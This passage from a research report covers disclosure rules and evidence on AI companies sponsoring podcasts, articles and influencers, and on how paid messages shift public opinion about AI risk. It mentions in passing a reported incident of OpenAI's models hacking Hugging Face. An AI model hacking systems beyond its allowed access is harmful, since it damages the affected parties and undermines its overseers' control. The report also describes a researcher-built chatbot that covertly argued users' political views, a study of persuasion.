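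FTC staff also consider a carmaker that pays to spread a favourable review it didn't pay for. The paid link to the review is an ad, even though the review isn't. Concealing the payment is probably deceptive if readers think editors chose the link. Influencers in the Urban Legend campaigns seem to have done something similar, except that many of their links promoted a policy.

### Radio and television

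The Federal Communications Commission (FCC) has a broader rule for broadcasters. A station must identify whoever paid for any material when it airs, whether or not the material sells a product. If an organisation sponsors material on a political or controversial subject, the station must also put a list of the organisation's executives or directors in an online public file, according to the FCC's *Sections 73.1212, 76.1615 and 76.1715, Sponsorship Identification* (2025).

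If Build American AI bought a radio spot about the threat from China, the station would have to name the group and list the people who run it. The sponsor identification rules cover broadcasters and cable operators, but not podcasts or TikTok videos. Even on the radio, listeners would not learn who funds the group.

### Influencers and elections

The Federal Election Commission (FEC) requires some political advertising to carry a notice of who paid for it. According to the FEC's *Internet Communication Disclaimers and Definition of “Public Communication”* (2022), this applies to public communications that are made by political committees, expressly urge people to vote for or against a federal candidate, or ask for contributions. A nonprofit's video that discusses Chinese AI without naming a candidate normally fits none of these categories.

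Even for election messages, the FEC's *Technological Modernization* (2024) doesn't require a notice when a committee pays an influencer to post its video. It does require one when the committee pays a social media company to show the same video to more people. The commission reasoned that the influencer's followers have "sought out such communications". That argument is weak where the payment is secret, because they chose to follow the influencer and not the committee. Opponents of a wider rule had a better argument, that it could discourage ordinary people from discussing politics online.

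Most platforms have their own disclosure rules for such posts but enforce them unevenly, according to Axios' *FEC signals it will not regulate political social media influencers* (2023).

| What someone pays for | Disclosure to the audience under US federal rules |
|---|---|
| A host's praise for a chatbot | Required, unless listeners already expect the payment |
| A sponsored article that recommends a product | Required, unless it is obviously an ad |
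| A sponsored article on AI's benefits that names no product | Unclear |
| A radio or television spot on AI policy | Required |
| An influencer's video on Chinese AI | No clear requirement |
| An influencer's post urging a vote for a candidate | Not required by the FEC |
| Wider circulation of that post, bought from the platform | Required |
| A licence to use a publisher's articles | Not required |

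Campaign Legal Center's *Petition for Rulemaking to Require Disclaimers on Paid Political Communications* (2025) asks the Federal Election Commission (FEC) to require notices on influencers' paid political posts. The FEC once reasoned that the public could find such payments in committees' spending reports. Campaign Legal Center answers that committees usually pay a marketing agency, so the reports name the agency and not the influencers. The Biden and Harris campaign, for example, reported paying nearly $4 million to one such agency, which doesn't appear to publish a list of the influencers it hires.

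The petition relies on existing election law, so the new notices would probably apply to a super PAC such as Leading the Future but not to Build American AI's videos about China. The FEC can't adopt them now because it has only two of the four commissioners it needs to act, and it hasn't met for over a year and a half (Greenwood, 2026, *Trump's FEC Nominees Will Finally Get a Senate Vote*). More than 300 cases are waiting, and nearly a third are close to the five-year limit for bringing them. On 1 December 2026, a Senate committee approved two nominees, whose confirmation would restore the quorum.

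### Britain and the European Union

British rules on product advertising, like the American ones, require ads to be obviously identifiable. Since November 2023, British election law has also required paid digital political material to name its promoter. But this law covers material meant to affect support for parties, candidates, elected officials or a side in a referendum, so a general video about the AI race could fall outside it too.

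The EU's regulation on the transparency and targeting of political advertising, which has applied in full since October 2025, covers paid messages designed to influence legislation as well as elections. A group that paid a European influencer to attack an AI bill would generally have to make sure the post named it as the sponsor. The regulation covers much of what American rules leave out. However, Google and Meta stopped selling political ads in the EU because of it, so campaigners lost a legitimate way to reach people. Some of them may turn to influencers, whose posts are harder to police.

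### What outlets disclose by choice

News organisations often disclose more than the law requires. The Society of Professional Journalists, an American association, tells journalists in its ethics code to avoid conflicts of interest, disclose those they can't avoid, and deny advertisers favoured treatment. The code is voluntary and has little influence on podcasters who, like TBPN's hosts, insist that they aren't journalists.

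Vox, a news site whose parent company has a deal with OpenAI, has told readers of its AI articles about the partnership and added, "Our reporting remains editorially independent." Readers learn that the deal exists, but not what OpenAI pays, when the contract ends or what would happen if Vox lost the deal. They also can't check the promise of independence. Vox's Future Perfect section, which often covers AI risk, has also disclosed that a foundation run by an early investor in Anthropic helps fund it.

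Casey Newton has opened Platformer columns about AI with the words "My boyfriend works at Anthropic." No advertising rule would require this disclosure in an ordinary column, but it tells readers about a tie that could easily matter more than an advertisement and that they were unlikely to discover themselves. On Hard Fork, the podcast Newton and Kevin Roose made for The New York Times, the hosts also mentioned the newspaper's lawsuit against OpenAI and Microsoft when discussing those companies. Reveal did the same with its own publisher's lawsuit.

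Notes like these describe current ties and rarely mention a company that is negotiating a deal or one that sponsored the show last year, though the host may still be grateful to that past sponsor. A publisher in talks with OpenAI has a strong reason not to offend the company, and confidentiality probably prevents it from telling readers about the talks. The FTC counts even the possibility of payment as a connection when someone recommends a product, which is a stricter standard than newsrooms usually apply.

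Outlets also apply their own disclosure policies unevenly. Axios leaves its OpenAI deal out of most articles about the company, and NBC News added its note about the Tarbell Center only after OpenAI complained.

### Whether people notice

Michelle Amazeen of Boston University and Bartosz Wojdynski of the University of Georgia tested whether readers recognise sponsored content. They showed 738 American adults a 515-word article about smartphones and online banking, which a marketing agency had made for Bank of America. The article was labelled as an ad, but fewer than one in ten participants recognised it as one (Mcalpine, 2019, *Fewer than one in 10 people can distinguish online sponsored content*). Those who did tended to be younger and better educated, and to read news for information more than for entertainment.

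The online survey used only one banking article, so its rate can't be applied to all sponsored content. Participants may have read the article less carefully than something they had chosen, and readers of a specialist AI newsletter probably resemble the participants who did better. But a 2016 study by Stanford researchers, cited by Drilled, had a similar result, with 80% of students mistaking such ads for news stories.

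Amazeen said in Majid (2022), *Sponsored content for publishers*, that more people recognised the ads when the labels were clearer, and that people who thought the disclosure was transparent reacted less negatively to the ad. These results suggest that readers mind an honest label less than finding out later that they were reading an ad. Amazeen recommends the plain word "advertisement" over terms such as "partner post".

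A label also has to stay with the article when people share it. Amazeen reported in The Conversation, a site for academics, that labels disappear more than half the time when people share sponsored content on Facebook and Twitter. This happened to Amazeen with an American Petroleum Institute ad. If a developer's sponsored article about AI safety lost its label this way, many people would see the newspaper's name but no sign of who had paid for the article.

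### When disclosure makes advice worse

Even if everyone notices a disclosure, it might still fail, because it can change how the person with the conflict behaves. Daylian Cain, George Loewenstein and Don Moore tested this in *The Dirt on Coming Clean* (2005). They asked students to estimate the value of coins in a jar and paid them more for accurate guesses. These estimators saw the jar only briefly and from a distance, but each received advice from another student who could examine it closely.

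Some advisers earned more when the estimator guessed accurately. Others earned more when the estimator guessed high, which gave them a reason to exaggerate. The researchers told only some estimators about this conflict of interest.

| What the adviser was paid for | Average advice |
|---|---|
| Accurate guesses | About $16.50 |
| High guesses, with the conflict hidden | About $20.20 |
| High guesses, with the conflict disclosed | About $24.20 |

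The conflict of interest alone raised the advice by about $3.70, and disclosing it raised the advice by another $4, roughly doubling the bias. Estimators who knew about the conflict discounted the advice more, but not enough to offset the extra exaggeration, so they ended up worse off than estimators who didn't know about it.

Cain and colleagues suggest two reasons why advisers exaggerated more after disclosing a conflict of interest. Advisers may feel free to exaggerate once they have given a warning, because the estimator can no longer complain of being misled. They may also exaggerate because they expect the estimator to discount what they say. In *When Sunlight Fails to Disinfect* (2011), the same researchers found similar effects in further experiments.

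Other researchers have had mixed results. Huseyn Ismayilov and Jan Potters summarized theirs in the title of a 2013 paper, *Disclosing Advisor's Interests Neither Hurts Nor Helps*. In *The Burden of Disclosure* (2013), Sunita Sah, Loewenstein and Cain found that disclosure could make people trust advice less but follow it more, because they felt pressure to help the adviser or feared seeming to accuse the adviser of bias. The pressure weakened when people could decide in private.

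Disclosure worked better when advisers could choose whether to have a conflict. In *Nothing to Declare* (2014), Sah and Loewenstein found that advisers who would have to disclose a conflict often turned it down, and so gave less biased advice. The harm in the coin experiment may therefore depend on the advisers being unable to refuse the conflict.

### What carries over to host-read ads

The recognition studies apply best to sponsored articles and influencers' posts. A host who says that Claude sponsors the episode and then describes the product makes the payment fairly obvious. But listeners can't tell from any label on the ad whether the sponsorship affected the other 90 minutes.

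The coin experiment is a closer match for those 90 minutes, but still a loose one. A podcaster could feel that naming Anthropic as a sponsor makes it acceptable to go easy on the company. But the student advisers were advising strangers, while a podcaster has a reputation and an audience that can leave. A host can also decline a sponsor, as the advisers in *Nothing to Declare* could decline a conflict of interest. Pressure to please an adviser probably has little effect on someone listening alone on a train.

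Listeners would find it harder to correct for the bias than the estimators did, who knew that a conflicted adviser wanted a high guess and could at least adjust downwards. Someone who hears that Anthropic sponsors a show doesn't know whether to expect too much talk of extinction or too little. If they trust the host less about everything, they may also dismiss a warning the sponsor didn't influence.

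Researchers could test how disclosure affects audiences by playing listeners the same interview with an AI sponsor, an unrelated sponsor and no sponsor, then asking how serious the risks of AI seem. To find out whether disclosure affects hosts, they would have to follow shows before and after a stricter disclosure policy was adopted.

### Proposed remedies

Clearer labels have the most direct evidence behind them, because they help more readers recognize advertising. They are also cheap, and a publisher could put the word "advertisement" in the headline or image so that it still appears when the item is shared. But labels only cover the paid item, and much of the worry about AI sponsorship concerns the unsponsored journalism around it.

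A public register of sponsors would deal with more of that. Everything-PR's *Podcast Sponsor Disclosure* (2026) checked the show notes of five episodes from three large podcasts that aren't mainly about AI, and found that all five named their sponsors. One of the podcasts, The Tim Ferriss Show, also keeps a public page of its sponsors and their offers. Five hand-picked episodes are weak evidence about podcasts in general, and a page of offers is partly a sales tool. A more useful register would give the dates of each sponsorship, keep former sponsors on the list, and show roughly what share of income came from AI companies.

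Few listeners would read a public register of sponsorships. The United States has published drug companies' payments to doctors in a federal database since 2014, and surveys have found that few patients know about it. The register would be more useful to researchers. To compare AI podcasts before and after sponsorship, they need to know when each sponsor arrived and left, and at present they would have to reconstruct those dates from old episodes. Hosts might also be more careful if they knew someone could make this comparison, though this is a guess.

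An outlet can also refuse some sponsorships. Drilled and DeSmog recommend that credible outlets let their reporters have the final word on politicised topics instead of selling issue ads about them. The New York Times keeps oil and gas sponsors away from its climate journalism. An AI podcast could similarly run AI developers' ads in its product reviews but not in episodes on AI risk, although the host would still know who was paying for the rest of the show.

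Refusing all AI companies' money would remove that problem. The cigarette studies give some support for refusal, though selection may explain part of their results. But refusal can create a new dependence, like Transformer's dependence on one foundation. A small podcast that turned away AI developers might end up with a single sponsor of another kind.

Limiting the share of an outlet's income that comes from any one company, and from AI companies together, would fit the older evidence on dependence better. Nobody appears to have tested such a limit, and the older studies don't show where to set it. The average magazine in the cigarette study got only 6% of its advertising revenue from tobacco. Few specialist AI shows could meet a limit that low if most of their sponsors sell AI.

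## Does paid content change what the public thinks about AI risk?

Several studies published in 2025 and 2026 found that headlines, articles or a talk about AI risk can change people's opinions, at least for an hour or so. But researchers or campaigners chose the messages, so the results don't show how sponsored podcasts and videos have affected public opinion. In other industries, media coverage seems to have changed people's behavior. Investors put money into funds that magazines recommended, and coverage of vehicle recalls may have prevented some road deaths.

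Paid content could persuade people, for example that chatbots are safe for children, or it could change how often they think about a subject, which researchers call agenda setting. A parent who already believes that chatbots can harm children may never consider this when voting if the shows they follow don't mention it. Allaham and colleagues studied news about AI risks partly because older research had found that coverage influences which issues people consider important. A sponsor that wanted a host to drop a subject would rely on agenda setting, but most experiments on AI messages measure persuasion.

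### Experiments with messages about AI

The largest experiments tested the common complaint that talk of extinction distracts people from present harms. *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms* (Hoes and Gilardi, 2025) reports three experiments with 10,800 people in the United States and Britain. Some read five headlines, with short introductions, about AI as a threat to humanity. Others read about present harms or AI's benefits, and a control group read nothing. In two of the three experiments, the extinction headlines raised ratings of AI's ability to cause a catastrophe by 0.25 to 0.28 points on a five-point scale.

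Reading about extinction didn't consistently reduce concern about present harms. In one experiment, people who had done so rated the impact of present harms 0.42 points lower on a ten-point scale, but a larger experiment didn't replicate this result. Whichever headlines they had read, participants thought AI was more likely to cause present harms than catastrophes. These experiments are good evidence that extinction stories don't make readers stop caring about bias or job loss. They are weaker evidence about agenda setting, because survey respondents can rate every risk as serious, but a podcast that spends its full hour on extinction can't also cover copyright.

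Longer texts also changed some views. In *Does Anthropomorphic Language Impact Public Perceptions of AI?*, Hou, Hao and colleagues (2026) gave 97 Americans excerpts from three articles about catastrophic risks. Afterwards, the readers viewed AI's effect on society less favorably and had less faith in safety testing. Their views on whether people might lose control of AI didn't clearly change, which is surprising because the excerpts were meant to alarm them. The result on society is the most reliable because it came from one question asked both before and after the reading, while the questions about control and testing differed.

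Another 718 people in the same study read neutral explanations of AI, some of which described it in human terms, such as how it "thinks". The human terms made little difference to readers' views. If that holds for other changes of wording, a sponsor would gain more by influencing which subjects a host covers than which words the host uses.

The study closest in format to a podcast took place at a book talk at Harvard. Nate Soares, who heads the Machine Intelligence Research Institute and co-wrote a book on extinction from AI, spoke for 13 minutes, then talked with the physicist Greg Kestin for about 35 minutes. Kestin and Soares (2026) report in *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* that the average estimate of the risk among 89 attendees rose from 50.5% to 56.9%. Among people who had known little about the subject, it rose by 12 points. None of the ten self-described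 experts raised their estimate, and two lowered it.

Soares was therefore measuring the effect of his own talk, without a comparison group. The audience was also unusual, since the median AI researcher in a 2023 survey put a similar risk at 5%. But podcast audiences choose their shows too, and the difference between newcomers and experts is plausible, because people who have heard the arguments many times have less reason to change their views when they hear them again.

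Messages in favour of AI also change people's views. Brodeur, Cook and Valenta (2025), in *Perceptions of Artificial Intelligence and Environmental Sustainability*, gave 2,142 Americans a short text on how AI helps or harms the environment, or no text. They scored beliefs about AI's environmental effect from −100 (harmful) to 100 (good). The favourable text raised the average by 20.5 points and the unfavourable text lowered it by 29.4. The unfavourable text raised support for regulating AI companies by only 5.4 points on a scale of the same length, but the favourable text raised support for government subsidies for AI-enabled heating and cooling by 15.4 points.

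The favourable text was mainly about saving energy in buildings, but it also made people 8 points more willing to pay for a chatbot. These were stated intentions, and people might not have paid. Still, the result suggests why a developer might sponsor cheerful content about AI that names none of its products.

### Whether the speaker matters

Brodeur and colleagues also varied who delivered the message, but this made little difference. The favourable text raised beliefs by 20.4 points when it came from a scientist and 20.7 when it came from a news outlet. Gallegos, Shani and colleagues (2026) reported a similar result in *Labeling messages as AI-generated does not reduce their persuasive effects*. The 1,601 Americans in their study found policy messages about as persuasive when they knew AI had written them.

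Neither experiment named a sponsor. A scientist and a journalist seem to have nothing to sell, so people might react quite differently to a text from OpenAI. Experiments that name an AI company as the sponsor and then measure views of AI risk seem to be rare, and there may be none.

Focus groups offer tentative evidence that people's response to a warning about AI can depend on who gives it. *Topline AI-related findings from conservative and liberal dial tests* (Engagious, 2026) describes tests of a script that cited warnings from Elon Musk, Sam Altman and Dario Amodei. Liberals found these warnings fairly convincing, but conservatives didn't. In August the consultants replaced the warnings with the story of OpenAI's models hacking Hugging Face, and both groups took catastrophic risks more seriously. The consultants also changed other parts of the script, and they didn't assign people to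 scripts at random. But if the new story caused the shift, one widely reported incident could change opinion more than a campaign built around famous names.

### Covert persuasion by a chatbot

Most of these studies measured opinions straight after the message, so they can't show whether the effects lasted. *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views* (Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla, 2026) reports a much longer experiment, in which the researchers built a chatbot and recruited 3,160 people to use it. After four weeks of ordinary use, one group's chatbot spent eight weeks arguing against each user's view of universal basic income (a regular government payment to everyone) whenever the subject came up naturally. The other participants used an unmodified chatbot, and some of them ended with a single conversation in which a chatbot argued openly against their view.

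The table gives the effects in standard deviations, which allow comparison between different questions. The third row comes from a side experiment in which the researchers paid people to discuss social media with the chatbot.

| What the chatbot did | Effect | When the researchers measured it |
|---|---|---|
| Argued covertly about basic income for eight weeks | 0.034 | At the end of the eight weeks |
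| Argued openly about basic income once | 0.36 | Right after the conversation |
| Praised social media in a conversation on that subject | 0.17 | 0.10 remained three weeks later |

Covert persuasion moved support for a payment of $1,500 a month by about 1 percentage point, while the open conversation moved it by 21. The margin of error for the covert effect runs from −1.6 to 3.7 points, so the effect could be zero. The comparison also favours the open conversation, because its effect had no time to fade. Coefficient Giving, the Tarbell Center's main funder, paid for the study, but it is worried about AI, so its funding is unlikely to explain a reassuring result.

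Covert persuasion had so little effect partly because people saw so little of it. Four in ten people in the covert group never saw basic income mentioned, even after the researchers added prompts that encouraged users to talk about the economy. When the subject came up, the chatbot typically wrote only 54 words about it, compared with 212 in the open conversation. Among people who did receive its arguments, Velez and colleagues estimate an effect of 0.068, still only a fifth of the effect of the open conversation.

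A podcast episode on AI risk should be more persuasive than a few words slipped into a chat with this chatbot about household budgets. A podcast's host chooses the subject, so everyone who plays the episode hears about AI risk, whereas a chatbot's user decides what to discuss. The host may also talk for an hour, to people who have listened for years.

On the other hand, a host can't answer each listener's objections, and many listeners already agree with the host. An ordinary ad is also probably less persuasive than a conversation. *Benchmarking Political Persuasion Risks Across Frontier Large Language Models* (Chen, Kalla and Le, 2026) found that chatbots were more persuasive than standard campaign ads in experiments with 19,145 people. So neither 1 point nor 21 points is an estimate of a sponsored podcast's effect.

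The chatbot also added arguments, while the main worry about sponsors is that hosts will leave things out. People in the covert group rated their chatbot as slightly more biased and were less willing to recommend it, but listeners would have a harder time noticing a subject that never came up.

### News coverage and quitting smoking

Years of coverage may matter more than any single message. From 1950 to the early 1980s, the rate at which middle-aged American smokers quit broadly followed the number of magazine articles about smoking and health. In most years before 1955, fewer than 0.5% of smokers aged 35 to 50 quit. In 1964, when the US surgeon general published a report on the harms of smoking, magazines ran 75 such articles, the most in any year of the period, and more than 2.5% of smokers in this age group quit. Both numbers then fell.

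Quitting followed news coverage less closely when experts seemed to disagree. In January 1954, weeks after the tobacco executives' meeting in New York, the industry announced a research committee in full-page ads in 448 newspapers. For several years, magazines often printed the committee's reply next to articles on new evidence, and quitting didn't follow coverage closely in that period. Around 1978, articles about a possible "safe" cigarette became common, and quitting declined even though coverage had risen. This suggests that an industry can weaken the effect of bad news by adding doubt, without preventing any story from being published.

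All of this evidence is correlational. The surgeon general's report could have led to both the articles and the quitting, even if few smokers read the articles. Anti-smoking announcements on television also helped for a few years, until 1971. The figures on quitting rely on former smokers' memories of when they stopped, and the rate at which teenagers took up smoking didn't follow the coverage at all.

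AI risk also differs from smoking because smokers can act on a warning on their own, by quitting. Someone who fears that humans will lose control of AI can't remove the danger by cancelling a subscription, and has to vote or campaign with others. Whether people think about AI risk at all may therefore matter more than what they would tell a pollster.

The little evidence on public attention to AI suggests that news events drive it. Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues (2025), in *From Catastrophic to Concrete*, report that online searches for "AI regulation" stayed near zero until late August 2025, when the press covered suicides linked to chatbots. Searches for "AI extinction" stayed very low throughout, despite years of prominent warnings. They also asked 1,063 Americans which messages would most move them to act, for example by signing a petition. Messages about jobs ranked first, those about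 children second, and those about extinction last.

People may have picked messages they already agreed with. The paper was also written by campaigners who want the public to demand regulation, and it predates the Hugging Face hack. But if worries about jobs and children are what move people to act, a sponsor that feared regulation would gain more from less coverage of those subjects than from less talk of extinction.

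### Polls and spending

Many Americans are worried about AI. In October 2025 the University of Wisconsin–Madison (2026) surveyed 2,519 adults, and 48.6% called AI very or extremely risky for society. *The AI Safety Majority* (AI Policy Institute, 2026) reports a June poll of 1,007 likely voters, 86% of whom wanted a guaranteed off switch for the most powerful systems. The institute favours regulation, and few people would say no if asked whether they wanted an off switch.

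These polls and the NBC News poll of March 2026 asked different questions, so they don't form a trend. Trippenbach and colleagues come closest to describing one, writing that concern about loss of control had held steady at around 60% in various polls. But they wrote this in November 2025, before OpenAI's purchase of TBPN, Tarbell's grants to NPR and most of the spending on the midterm elections.

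AI companies' advertising has grown steeply and clearly hasn't made the public relaxed about AI, but it may still have reduced worry. Suppose 50% of people are worried in January and 55% in December, after a year of heavy advertising. If 60% would have been worried without the ads, the ads reduced worry even though the poll shows a rise. Spending by groups that warn about AI, and news of layoffs, lawsuits and a hack by OpenAI's own models, may have increased worry over the same period.

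Public opinion may also affect how much AI companies spend on ads, since they seem to advertise partly to win trust. If they advertise more when people are worried, ads and worry will rise together even if the ads reassure people.

Researchers could learn more by comparing how opinion changed in places where an ad ran and places where it didn't. This method would suit the super PACs' television ads, though the super PACs chose where to run them for political reasons. It would be much harder to use with podcasts, which people can hear anywhere.

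### Researchers, investors and legislators' staff

A show could matter without changing any votes if its listeners build AI, invest in it or help write laws about it. TBPN's core audience is founders and executives, for example, so if the show changed their views even slightly, the effects could be large.

The best evidence on AI researchers comes from an experiment in *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* (Field, 2025). Field surveyed 111 AI experts, most of them academics, and randomly assigned each to read one of four passages. Three warned about the dangers of technology, and the fourth was an ordinary news article about AI. The experts' views shifted only slightly, and the shifts could have been due to chance. However, with fewer than 30 people per passage, the experiment could easily have missed a moderate effect. Only about one in ten of the experts Field contacted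 took part.

Many of these experts knew little about the arguments for AI risk. Of them, 63% had at most heard of "instrumental convergence", the idea that advanced AI systems would tend to seek the same things, such as their own survival, whatever their final goals. The least concerned experts were the least familiar with such ideas. Learning about these ideas may increase concern, or people who are already concerned may read more about them.

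A technical audience can therefore include many people who are new to AI risk, the group whose views changed most at the Harvard talk. If engineers first hear about these ideas on specialist shows, a sponsor that discouraged hosts from discussing them could affect what engineers know as well as what they think. This inference combines two small studies, neither of which tested a podcast.

The argument that paid content influences investors and legislators' staff rests on who follows these shows, not on measured changes in their views. The people who bought the funds that magazines recommended mostly couldn't easily judge them, whereas a venture capitalist who watches TBPN has other sources, including the founders it interviews. Congressional staff also hear from lobbyists and constituents, and their offices reportedly already link Leading the Future with OpenAI. Knowing who is paying lets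 staff discount an argument, but it doesn't help them notice a risk that nobody has mentioned to them.
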